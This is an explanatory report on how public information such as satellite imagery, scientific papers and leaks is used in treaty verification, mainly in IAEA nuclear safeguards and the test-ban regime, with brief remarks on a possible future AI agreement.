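# Open-source information in treaty verification, from nuclear safeguards to a possible AI agreement

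## What treaty verification is and where public information enters it

Treaty verification is how the parties to an international agreement, or an organisation acting for them, check whether each party is meeting its obligations. It matters most in arms control, where a state that cheats in secret gains from the restraint of the others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, runs the most developed system, which it calls safeguards. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to bombs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a separate monitoring network for detecting nuclear explosions. A preparatory commission in Vienna already runs the network, although the treaty has not entered into force.

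Both systems rely mainly on official information: reports from states and measurements by inspectors and instruments. But much relevant evidence is public. Companies sell satellite images of nuclear sites, and scientists publish papers that reveal what their laboratories work on. Anyone with the time and skill can study this material and publish a finding about a state's conduct. Whether that finding has any effect within a treaty system depends on who collects information there, who assesses it and who makes the decisions.

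### Monitoring, verification and compliance

A treaty body's work can be divided into three steps, carried out by different people, though writers on arms control often call all of it "verification". Monitoring means collecting data, for example with a camera in a fuel store, a seismometer or a satellite. Verification, in the narrower sense, means comparing those data with what a state has promised or reported. Finally, governments judge compliance. They decide whether a state has broken its obligations and what should follow, weighing political interests as well as evidence.

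Iran's nuclear programme shows how separate these steps can be. In 2002 a dissident organisation exposed an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* places this exposure at the start of the IAEA's investigation. It was monitoring by people with no official role, and it did not by itself show a violation. Under the original reporting rule, described in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state had to provide preliminary design information on a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. In 1992 the IAEA's governing board approved a stricter rule that requires a state to report a facility once it decides to build it, but Iran did not accept that rule until 2003. So in 2002 Iran could lawfully keep silent about a plant that did not yet hold any uranium.

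Verification followed when IAEA inspectors compared Iran's reports with what they found in the country. They uncovered extensive undeclared activities and breaches of Iran's safeguards obligations. The political step took longer, and the agency's governing board did not send the case to the United Nations Security Council until 2006.

The IAEA's Secretariat, the professional staff under the Director General, does the monitoring and verification. Around 2020 its safeguards department had more than 750 regular staff, including about 270 inspectors. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, judges compliance. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report it to the Agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. In theory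 this sequence is automatic, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. In practice the Board's member governments can wait a long time after finding non-compliance before reporting it. The Vienna non-proliferation centre VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance in the history of safeguards up to June of that year.

The latest round of the Iranian dispute had such an interval. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel and the United States then attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and by the end of that month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA, 2025). Iran afterwards kept inspectors away from the damaged sites (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). On 7 September 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the Agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken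 record of previously declared nuclear material, more than a year earlier, as quoted by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. Two days later the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 in favour, three against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstentions (Express Tribune, 2026). Iran's mission called the resolution political.

By then monitoring had largely stopped, so the Secretariat could not verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The Board could still act, because a refusal of access bears on compliance regardless of what inspectors would have found. The IAEA lists such a refusal first among its examples of a possible "anomaly", a condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the Agency from reaching a conclusion about a state.

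Under the test-ban treaty, each member state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The treaty text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University lists three organs, which are a Conference of the States Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The Technical Secretariat collects and processes data from the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations that record seismic waves, sound and airborne radioactivity, and passes the results to the member states. The IAEA's staff, by contrast, draw a formal conclusion about every state with a safeguards agreement and review it each year.

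A government that suspects a test can ask the other state to explain, or it can request an on-site inspection. Article IV.C of the treaty encourages states to try clarification first where possible, though the Open Nuclear Network (2024) notes that this mechanism has received far less attention than the stations and the inspections. Once the treaty is in force, an inspection will need the votes of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members. That vote is a political decision, even if every member has the same seismic data.

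### Declarations and safeguards agreements

In nuclear safeguards, verification data is compared chiefly with a state's declaration, its own account of its nuclear material, facilities and related activities. States without nuclear weapons must provide one under the comprehensive safeguards agreements they conclude with the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, and the IAEA may use them only to verify that the material does not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. According to the US Department of Energy, there were 175 such agreements in early 2020.

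A new party sends the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. It then reports changes in its stocks and supplies information on the design of its facilities. Inspectors have to establish that the declaration is both correct and complete. If a state lists 200 fuel assemblies in a storage pool, inspectors can test correctness by counting them. Completeness is harder to establish, because they must satisfy themselves that the state has no further material at a site it never mentioned.

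In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. That discovery, and trouble over North Korea soon afterwards, led the Agency to look for ways of testing completeness. In May 1997 the Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state may choose to add to its safeguards agreement and that binds it once in force. The state then declares much more, including:

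- research and development connected with the nuclear fuel cycle;
- the buildings on its nuclear sites;
- uranium mines;
- the manufacture of nuclear-related items and the export of specified equipment.

The protocol also allows "complementary access", visits outside the normal inspection routine. Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a place on a site they are already visiting.

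These provisions affect what the IAEA can do with a public report. Suppose a published satellite image shows a large, heavily ventilated building missing from a state's declaration. Under the protocol, the IAEA can seek access to resolve a question about the declaration's correctness and completeness, and a visit can follow within a day. Without a protocol, it can still ask for an explanation, which can lead to a long correspondence. It can also carry out a special inspection if it considers the state's information inadequate, but it must consult the state first and needs the state's agreement for access to additional places.

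### Kinds of information

Open-source information is information that anyone can lawfully obtain, free or for a fee. The IAEA's glossary defines it slightly more loosely, as "information available to the public from sources external to the IAEA". Its examples are government publications, material from nuclear operators and manufacturers, scientific and technical literature, trade records, satellite imagery and news reports. The glossary has no legal force, but it shows how the Agency's staff use the terms.

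The same glossary defines third-party information as information about one state that another state, an organisation or an individual voluntarily gives the IAEA. A government might pass on a record of an export licence it refused, or data from its intelligence services. Third-party information differs from open-source information in how it reaches the Agency and who else can see it. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, most of the information the Agency uses comes from states' own reports and its own inspections and analysis, and third-party information is a very small part. Staff validate this information and compare it with other evidence during State Evaluation, the Agency's continuing assessment of each state.

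National technical means are a state's own monitoring systems, such as reconnaissance satellites and seismic stations. Their data stay secret until the state decides to share them. Data that a government shares with the IAEA become third-party information. The test-ban treaty does not list national technical means among the components of its verification regime, but the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* points out that this does not bar states from using them.

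A whistleblower report comes from someone with inside access who discloses what an employer or government wants to hide. The report can be public or third-party information, depending on who receives it. A technician who writes privately to the IAEA is probably supplying third-party information, although the glossary's phrase "relating to another State" fits a foreign government better than a citizen reporting on his own country. If the technician goes to a newspaper instead, the resulting article is open-source information. The physicist Joseph Rotblat wanted citizens to report their own governments' violations, a practice he called societal verification.

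"Open-source intelligence" is the most confusing of these terms because people use it for material, a government activity and a hobby. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, separates the official discipline from the work of outsiders. Government analysts answer a specific requirement, work under central standards and deliver their product to a known user. Public analysts mostly choose their own subjects and publish the results, and it is unclear to whom they answer. Ashdown ranks neither above the other and grants that public analysts can be quicker and more inventive. But the label "intelligence" may suggest official checks that nobody has carried out. It is safer to call the material "open-source information" and the independent people who publish findings from it "outside analysts".

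### Hard cases

A purchased satellite image is open-source information. The IAEA's definition expressly includes images it buys from commercial vendors, and the Agency routinely uses them to check declarations and plan visits. Charging for an image does not make it secret, but it limits who can repeat the analysis. Ashdown notes that the price may be prohibitive and that access can depend on personal connections or the vendor's release policy. If a government buys an image and gives it to the IAEA, the delivery is third-party information, but the image itself is still open-source. The Agency can then order its own copy instead of relying on the government's.

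A leaked document posted online is harder to classify. Anyone can read it, so it seems to meet the IAEA's definition, which does not mention lawfulness. Under the stricter definition, it qualifies only where a reader may lawfully obtain it, which varies by country. Ashdown reports that some civil-society organisations treat leaked data as open source while others forbid their staff to use it. A newspaper article about the leak is open-source information under either definition. Meeting these definitions does not show that the document is genuine, since forgers can post files online too.

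A public report that repeats a government tip is the most deceptive of these cases because it looks like independent evidence. Suppose an intelligence service tells the IAEA about a hidden workshop and also briefs a research institute, which publishes the claim as its own finding. The report is open-source information and agrees with the tip, but both come from the same service. Corroboration requires a source that does not depend on the other, such as an image that the Agency obtained and interpreted itself. For the same reason, it matters how the dissidents who announced Natanz in 2002 learned about it. If a foreign service told them, their announcement publicized that service's information but added no independent evidence.

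### Three questions about a public finding

Even after a piece of information has been classified, what a treaty body can do with it depends on whether the finding is true, whether the treaty allows its use, and whether states will accept action based on it.

Each treaty has its own legal rules about what information can be used in verification, and even an accurate finding may not qualify. The IAEA may consider any information relevant to safeguards. Under the test-ban treaty, a state must base its request for an on-site inspection on data from the International Monitoring System, its national technical means, or both. A university seismologist who correctly identifies an explosion therefore cannot trigger an inspection, and a government that believes the seismologist must still support its request with data from one of those sources.

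Acceptance by states depends on whether the parties, including the accused one, consider the process fair. Better evidence may help, but it is not enough on its own. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Iran rejected the legal basis of the Board's September 2026 resolution. Satellite images could not resolve that objection.

These questions are still hypothetical for AI, because no international AI agreement with a verification body is known to exist as of December 2026. The nearest steps are a France-led safety declaration and the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as non-binding. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 states agreed to establish the organisation in July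 2026 and that China presents it as a body for cooperation and governance.

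## How the IAEA uses public information to evaluate a state

In 1991, the year it uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA created a unit to analyse open sources. Until then, safeguards had concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. To test whether a state's declaration was complete, the Agency needed information that the state had not provided, some of which was already in libraries or for sale.

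### From Iraq to the State-level concept

The IAEA Director General's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (GOV/2014/41), written for the Board of Governors in 2014, includes a chronology of the changes that followed. For 1991, it records that the Agency used all the information it could get to check whether Iraq's declarations were correct and complete, and that the Department of Safeguards set up its open-source unit. It also records that the Secretariat told the Board it was using publicly available information and information that member states had collected by national means.

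Two years later the IAEA started a scheme under which states voluntarily report their exports and imports of nuclear material and certain equipment. It also began a wider review called Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and the two years planned for it. The first part, in 1995, covered measures the Agency already had legal authority to take, including better analysis of information from all sources. In the same year staff wrote the first State Evaluation Report, which brought together what the Agency knew about one country as a whole. Measures that needed new authority went into the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

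The protocol gave open-source analysts much more to compare their material with, because it requires a state to describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where the research uses no nuclear material. For example, a state's engineers might publish a paper on centrifuge design without ever having handled uranium. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the state has no duty to declare their work, so the paper would not contradict its declaration. Under the protocol, if a government programme paid for the research and the declaration omits it, the IAEA can ask the state about the discrepancy.

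By 2000 the Secretariat was telling the Board that the Agency could not conclude that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities without evaluating all the information available to it. From 2004 the Secretariat used the term "State-level concept" for the general approach of planning safeguards around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, within the limits of the state's safeguards agreement. Several governments suspected that this would give the Agency new powers, and the Secretariat wrote the 2014 document to answer their questions.

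The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out the current version of the concept, which in practice is a planning procedure. Staff first identify the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared fuel, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They then estimate how long each route would take and sort the routes by whether they would take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. Short routes, and routes that involve highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, get higher detection goals and therefore more inspection effort.

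The IAEA then sets a performance target for each step on a route, and staff choose the inspections and other measures that will meet it. They cannot schedule routine inspections of a plant they do not know exists, so for undeclared steps they rely on visits under the Additional Protocol and on work at headquarters, which includes collecting and analysing information. Studying scientific papers and satellite images is therefore part of the planned verification effort for a state.

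The resulting plan is a State-level approach. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had used the revised method to prepare or update these approaches for 45 states. All 45 had an Additional Protocol in force and had already received the Agency's most favourable annual conclusion. The change reduced the expected number of field visits or left it the same for almost all states.

### Three categories of information

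The 2014 document divides safeguards-relevant information into three categories:

- information from the state itself, such as accounting reports, facility designs, Additional Protocol declarations and anything it volunteers;
- information from the IAEA's own work, such as inspections, samples, camera recordings and statistical checks of a plant's material balance;
- other relevant information, which comes from open sources and third parties.

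The first two supplied "the great majority" of what the Agency used in 2014. States with comprehensive or voluntary agreements sent about 700,000 accounting entries a year, in roughly 14,600 reports, and about 2,100 Additional Protocol declarations. The smaller flows included around 150 reports a year of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that governments or companies had turned down.

These numbers are more than a decade old, and the Secretariat published them to reassure governments that outside information would not displace their own reports. They are also a poor measure of how much each source influences an evaluation. An accounting entry for the transfer of a few fuel assemblies between two declared buildings counts as one item. So does an article about an unreported experiment, though the article may change what inspectors ask for on their next visit. The IAEA gave no matching count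 of articles and images, so its figures don't show how often public information has changed the course of an evaluation.

The proportions also differ between states, with outside information making up more of the file where the state contributes least. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most reporting and inspection while the state stays below certain limits. The IAEA receives little information from these states and rarely inspects them, so staff look at what other countries report exporting to them and at reference works such as the "Red Book" on uranium resources and production. They also use the Agency's directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical machines contain depleted uranium as shielding.

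In 2025 the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, one kind of open source, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In the same year it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals. The similar totals for images and field verifications do not make the two equivalent, because an image takes an analyst's time and requires no permission from the state, whereas a field verification puts an inspector beside the material.

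In 2014 the Agency had contracts with about 20 commercial image providers and also used free services such as Google Earth. Its 2025 report describes how staff stream images online and choose them directly from a provider's catalogue. They can also order images from satellites that pass over a site frequently, and radar images, which can be taken at night or through cloud.

### The Open Source Information System

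The IAEA collects far more text than any team could read. Staff subscribe to commercial collections such as Factiva, a news archive, and Web of Science, an index of scientific literature. They also search patent databases, trade journals, company websites and the IAEA's own library of nuclear literature. The Department of Safeguards built a central database, the Open Source Information System, to sort this material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the system in detail, drawing on earlier papers by Sköld and colleagues and by Baude and colleagues.

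The system's software searches the web for a list of keywords on the nuclear fuel cycle and its materials and technologies. It retrieves news reports, government publications, company announcements, scientific articles, blog posts and social media entries. It can also store photographs, video and sound. New items arrive twice a day.

The software then tags each item with the country and any facility it concerns, the publisher or author, and the relevant stage of the fuel cycle, and ranks it by predicted relevance to safeguards. Each analyst is assigned a set of countries and then reviews their new entries, confirming or discarding each one and correcting wrong tags. Krawec estimates that this takes between five minutes and an hour a day, depending on the analyst's other duties. The confirmed entries go into the yearly review of the state.

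Suppose a university chemist publishes an article on turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate product in making uranium metal or the gas used in enrichment. The article is added to the database because it contains the words "uranium tetrafluoride". The software labels it with the chemist's country and with "conversion", the stage at which uranium changes its chemical form, and predicts that it is highly relevant. The analyst for that country opens the article, perhaps corrects the name of the laboratory, and keeps it. The IAEA has not yet examined whether the experiment took place or whether the state reported it.

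Manual review keeps false alarms out of the database, such as an article about a company that shares its name with a reactor, but it can't recover documents that the keyword search missed. Analysts never see a thesis that exists only on paper or an article that describes its subject in unexpected terms. An analyst with a few minutes for a whole country will also tend to open the highest-ranked entries first, so a relevant document that is ranked too low may go unread.

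The IAEA has been trying to collect more public information. In 2025 it reported progress in using machine learning to collect and process information, and said it was expanding its "continuous monitoring alerts", which bring new developments to staff between the yearly reviews. It also reported work on tools to increase the number of items that software gathers and a safeguards analyst then validates as relevant. Krawec proposes a public database for AI on the same pattern.

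### Validation and comparison

Entries in the database have been screened only for relevance. Staff with the right technical background assess an entry's quality before using it. The IAEA gives the example of an article on experiments in converting nuclear material. Staff check whether the source is credible, such as a reputable scientific journal, and look for technical flaws in the results. They then decide whether the work matters for safeguards, as it would if the experimenters had used nuclear material. If it does not, they stop evaluating the article.

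Staff also validate the Agency's own data and the state's reports. When particles on a swipe sample do not fit the activities a state has declared, staff check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from elsewhere before raising the matter with the state.

IAEA staff next compare the state's reports, the inspection results and everything else in the file to find where they disagree. Some of these comparisons are mechanical. If two states carry out fuel-cycle research together, both should mention it in their Additional Protocol declarations, so staff can check one declaration against the other. They can also compare the depleted uranium that a state reports with the number and type of radiotherapy machines listed for its hospitals.

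A published article is harder to match because scientists do not write for inspectors. The scientists may have done the experiment in another country's laboratory, and that country was responsible for reporting the material. They may have run a computer simulation and described it loosely. The state may have declared the work under the name of a different institute. The experiment may also have used so little material that the accounts include it only as part of a larger batch. An analyst who knows the country can use the file to rule out some of these explanations, but often only the state can settle the rest.

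The IAEA calls this assessment of the whole file State Evaluation. A State evaluation group carries it out for each state with a safeguards agreement in force. A country officer from the division that runs inspections in that state leads the group, which includes specialists in the state's types of facilities. The group also writes the State-level approach and the annual plan of inspections, so the people who judge an article can change where inspectors go.

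The group works in confidence. The department keeps its information on a network separate from the rest of the IAEA, and staff see only what their duties require. The group follows set methods intended to limit individual bias. Its report is reviewed by the division, a director, a departmental committee and a section outside the group that checks quality. All of these reviewers are IAEA staff. A scientist or outside analyst whose work prompted a question will not usually hear about it, and cannot correct the Agency's reading of the work.

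### Following up with the state

When the group finds a disagreement it cannot explain, the IAEA approaches the state. According to the 2014 document, direct engagement is always the first step when the lead came from a third party. For a lead from an open-source article, the document lists three possible responses, which are a letter asking for clarification, an inspection and complementary access.

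The legal conditions for these responses are in INFCIRC/153, the model for states' comprehensive safeguards agreements, and in the model Additional Protocol, which adds to it.

| Tool | Legal source | Condition for using it | What the state has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | INFCIRC/153, paragraph 69; Additional Protocol, Article 2.c | A state report or declaration needs explanation or more detail | Supply the explanation |
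| Complementary access | Additional Protocol, Articles 4 and 5 | Depends on the place; away from nuclear sites, usually a question or inconsistency about the declaration | Admit inspectors at short notice, with limits to protect sensitive information |
| Special inspection | INFCIRC/153, paragraphs 73 and 77 | The IAEA considers the state's information inadequate for its task | Consult at once; agree to any additional access |

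A request for clarification has the lowest threshold. A state only has to answer questions about reports and declarations it has already made, so to require an answer, the IAEA must connect a newspaper story or an article to something in them. The IAEA can ask about other matters, which the state may answer voluntarily. A letter also does little harm if the article turns out to be wrong.

The conditions for complementary access depend on the place. On a declared nuclear site, the IAEA may choose places selectively, without a specific suspicion, to assure itself that no undeclared material or activity is there. At a declared research laboratory or factory away from any nuclear site, it must have a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency to resolve. It may also name a location that the state has not declared, to take environmental samples there. If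 the state cannot provide access to such a location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location or by other means.

When the IAEA wants access because of a question or an inconsistency, it must normally let the state explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. An article that conflicts with a declaration raises this kind of question. The protocol does not require the IAEA to prove that the article is accurate before asking to see the laboratory.

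Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153 allows special inspections on two grounds. One is to verify a special report, which a state must send after an unusual event such as a possible loss of material. The other applies when the IAEA considers that the information from the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for it to fulfil its responsibilities. An outside report can help show that information is missing, but the ground for the inspection is the state's failure to provide it.

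Paragraph 77 then requires the state and the Agency to consult at once, after which the IAEA may inspect more often than usual. If they disagree about whether the Agency needs access to more information or places, the dispute goes to the settlement procedure in the agreement, which can end in arbitration. If the Board decides that action is essential and urgent, it can also call on the state to act without delay. The Agency has very rarely requested a special inspection, because doing so implies that ordinary explanations have failed and is politically difficult for both sides.

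The IAEA reported in 2014 that in most cases it had been able to finish assessing third-party information and resolve the concern. Some of the tips had lacked credibility, and others had proved accurate. If there are credible indications of work related to nuclear weapons in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Agency follows up on them and informs its Board of Governors.

### Egypt's published papers

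Egypt is the clearest published case of scientific literature starting this process. In February 2005, the Director General reported to the Board (GOV/2005/9) that IAEA staff had found open publications by current and former employees of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority. These papers suggested that Egypt might have unreported material, activities and facilities related to uranium extraction and conversion, the irradiation of uranium and the reprocessing of irradiated material.

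The Agency raised the matter with Egypt in 2004, and inspectors visited the sites involved. Egypt then acknowledged that its scientists had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium in research reactors and dissolved some of the irradiated material. It had not reported these experiments, although its safeguards agreement required it to. It had also failed to declare other nuclear material, including imported uranium compounds. Egypt attributed such failures to uncertainty about its obligations and submitted corrected information.

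The papers gave the IAEA a list of possible experiments. The IAEA compared this list with Egypt's reports and found a discrepancy. After Egypt's acknowledgement and inspectors' checks of the material and laboratories, it concluded that Egypt had failed to report material and activities. An outside reader of the same papers could not have reached that conclusion, because state reports are confidential and the reader would not know whether the government had reported the experiments.

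The Director General regarded the repeated failures to report as a matter of concern. He also told the Board that the material and facilities inspectors had seen up to then were consistent with Egypt's account, and the Board did not declare Egypt in non-compliance. The IAEA had confirmed what the papers suggested about unreported work, but it had found no evidence that Egypt had diverted material to a weapon.

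Egypt's scientists had published their experiments under their own names. This makes the case a favourable one for open-source analysis, since people working on a secret weapon have strong reasons not to publish. Egypt also had no Additional Protocol, so the IAEA could not demand complementary access and depended more heavily on Egypt's cooperation. In its chronology, the IAEA lists 2005 as the year it told the Board that it had used open sources to assess a state's declaration, and it cites GOV/2005/9 among the documents for these developments.

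### The annual conclusion

For the annual conclusion, the State evaluation group sets out its findings in a report, which the responsible director approves. A departmental committee then recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the results for all states to the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report. The Board considers that report in a closed meeting and then authorises publication of the Safeguards Statement, which contains the conclusions and a summary. The most recent report, covering 2025, came before the Board in June 2026 (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026).

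For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA usually reaches one of two conclusions. The broader conclusion is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), this requires that staff found no sign that the state diverted declared material or misused declared facilities, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. If staff have not finished evaluating the last point, the conclusion covers only declared material.

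The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and reached conclusions for 179 of them, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report on the agency's latest statement. Of the 138 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, 75 received the broader conclusion. The IAEA was still evaluating whether the other 63 had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Two years earlier, the numbers were 74 and 62. The IAEA reached no conclusion for the remaining 11 states, whose small quantities protocols still follow the original text, which suspends the agency's right to verify in the country.

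The group of 63 includes any state whose evaluation is unfinished, whatever the reason, so being in it does not mean that the IAEA suspects the state. Public information can help to keep a state in the group, because staff must address all anomalies, questions and inconsistencies, such as a credible article that nobody has explained, before they draw a conclusion. Until the IAEA draws the broader conclusion, the state is not eligible for "integrated safeguards", under which the Agency can inspect declared facilities less often.

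The article alone cannot prove or rule out undeclared nuclear activity. If the state gives an explanation that fits the records, or inspectors visit the laboratory and find nothing undeclared, the article has no further effect on the Secretariat's conclusion. If the state refuses to answer or to open the laboratory, the Secretariat includes the refusal in its assessment. It then has to judge whether the whole file contains an indication that amounts to a safeguards concern. The case for a concern is stronger if a sample result also conflicts with the records than if there is only a suspicious article with no explanation.

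Reassuring public information has even less effect. Without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA still looks for signs of undeclared activity in a country, but it cannot give credible assurance that there is none. This is true even if the country's scientists publish only on medicine and electricity and satellite images show nothing unusual at its nuclear sites. In 2025 the IAEA limited its conclusion to declared material for 32 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. Egypt is one such state, and its answers about the published experiments did not make it eligible for the broader conclusion.

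## What public information can prove, alone and with other evidence

In most countries the IAEA can follow up a published article or a satellite image by sending inspectors. The two exceptions are North Korea, which expelled inspectors in 2009, and Iran, which has kept them out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. The Agency has since had to judge events in North Korea and at the bombed sites largely from outside. What it can learn that way depends on the quality of the evidence and on how common violations are.

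### Accuracy, independence and completeness

A finding is accurate if it matches what is at the site, and it can be partly accurate. The dissidents who revealed Iran's secret plant at Natanz in 2002 gave the right location but wrongly described it as a site for making nuclear fuel, according to *Open and Crowd-Sourced Data for Treaty Verification* (2014), a study by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government. That December, a Washington policy institute published satellite images of the plant and correctly identified it as a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium.

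A monitor is anyone who examines sites and reports the suspicious ones. A monitor's accuracy depends on both the share of real violations it catches and the share of innocent sites it wrongly reports. The first number means little without the second, because a monitor could catch every violation by reporting every site.

Two sources are independent if a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely. Two analysts who study the same photograph are only partly independent. One may notice a cooling tower that the other missed, but if the photograph is misdated, both will be wrong about when the tower was built.

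Completeness is the share of the relevant activity that a source could have revealed. Satellites photograph roofs and roads but not basements. Journals contain only the research that scientists chose to publish. Outside analysts watch some countries much more closely than others. So a lack of public evidence against a state is usually weak evidence that it is complying. It is meaningful evidence only if a violation would probably have left a public trace and somebody was looking for it.

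### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agreement covers 200 sites, of which 4 are in violation. A monitor examines every site and flags 70% of the violators, but also 5% of the compliant sites. On average, it flags 2.8 of the 4 violators and 9.8 of the 196 compliant sites, so only about 22% of the 12.6 flagged sites are in violation. False alarms outnumber correct flags, despite the low error rate, because there are 49 compliant sites for every violator.

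The flagged sites are then checked against a second source of equal quality, whose errors are independent of the first source's. It flags 70% of the 2.8 violators and 5% of the 9.8 compliant sites, or 1.96 violators and 0.49 compliant sites. About 80% of the sites that both sources flag are therefore real violations. The table shows how this result depends on the second source.

| What the sources report about a site | Violators (average) | Compliant sites (average) | Share in violation |
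|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, all 200 sites | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| First source flags it | 2.8 | 9.8 | 22% |
| First flags it, second reuses the same image and repeats the finding | 2.8 | 9.8 | 22% |
| First flags it, second agrees but shares half of the first's false alarms | 1.96 | 4.9 | 29% |
| First flags it, independent second source agrees | 1.96 | 0.49 | 80% |
| First flags it, independent second source does not | 0.84 | 9.31 | 8% |
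| First source examines it and does not flag it | 1.2 | 186.2 | 0.6% |

The monitor is 14 times as likely to flag a violator as a compliant site (70% divided by 5%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 14. The odds start at 4 to 196, or 1 to 49. One flag raises them to 2 to 7, and a second raises them to 4 to 1. A second report that only repeats the first would have appeared whether or not the site was in violation, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

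The intermediate case, with 29%, is probably common in practice. If one analyst mistakes a large ventilated factory for an enrichment plant in an overhead photograph, a second analyst with a different photograph may well do the same, because the building looks like one. Evidence of another kind, such as a purchase record or an environmental sample, is less likely to mislead in the same way.

The result also depends on how many sites are in violation. If only one of the 200 were, two independent flags on a site would make a violation there about 50% likely, not 80%. Nobody knows the true number in advance, so an analyst who puts a probability on a finding is also making an assumption about how often states cheat.

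A treaty body that acts only when both sources flag a violator will miss about half of the violators on average. It can therefore reasonably write a letter after one flag and wait for independent support before accusing anyone.

The last row of the table shows that, under favourable conditions, a site that the monitor examines and does not flag has a 0.6% chance of being in violation, down from 2%. This assumes the monitor catches 70% of violators. If the violations are underground and it catches only 10%, the chance falls only to 1.9%. Even at 70%, the monitor will miss at least one of the four violators about three times in four, if its chances of catching each one are independent. The calculation excludes secret sites that are not on the list of 200.

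### The JASON study

The US State Department and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency asked JASON whether open data was rigorous enough for treaty verification. The panel looked at cheap seismic and radiation sensors, commercial satellites, social media and phone cameras. It concluded, largely from briefings and published research, that their data was potentially useful for verification. It recommended that the government gain practical experience by running a complete project on an uncontroversial subject such as environmental monitoring.

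JASON considered independent confirmation the only reliable way to validate raw data. A single independent replication may be enough, in its view, but it is critical to establish that the second source is independent. A thousand reposts of one photograph therefore add nothing to its credibility, and software can produce them automatically. JASON saw repetition as useful only as a sign that something urgent is happening. The first indication in the United States of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China was a surge in text messages, which arrived before the seismic waves.

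Adding observers reduces only some kinds of error. If their errors are random and independent, the uncertainty of the average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so 100 times as many readings make it ten times smaller. If all the observers share a bias, for example because their detectors have the same fault, more readings may not help, and investigators need a different type of observation to find the bias. The misleading factory in the example above presents the same problem.

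JASON also proposed using what it called clutter, the natural variation in whatever a sensor or camera records. A seismometer constantly registers small tremors from storms and distant earthquakes, and it is hard for a forger to invent a record whose background agrees with the records from other stations. The background of a photograph may likewise indicate the place and time of day. The panel warned that such checks often establish only that an image is consistent with its claimed origin. Several checks together may still give enough confidence to accept the image.

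JASON thought that existing cryptography and data management were adequate for protecting data in storage or transmission, and cited the test-ban treaty's monitoring network as a working example. It deliberately left out the quality of the analysis. This is a large omission for satellite imagery, because the image is often genuine and the doubt is about what the building in it is for. At Natanz, validating the raw data would not have shown whether the site was a fuel factory or a centrifuge plant.

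The panel proposes different ways to motivate contributors depending on the task. People already publish huge numbers of photographs and readings for their own reasons, and many will share sensor data in return for a useful service such as an earthquake warning. Getting citizens to report on their own government is much harder, because they may need special equipment and may be in danger if the authorities find out.

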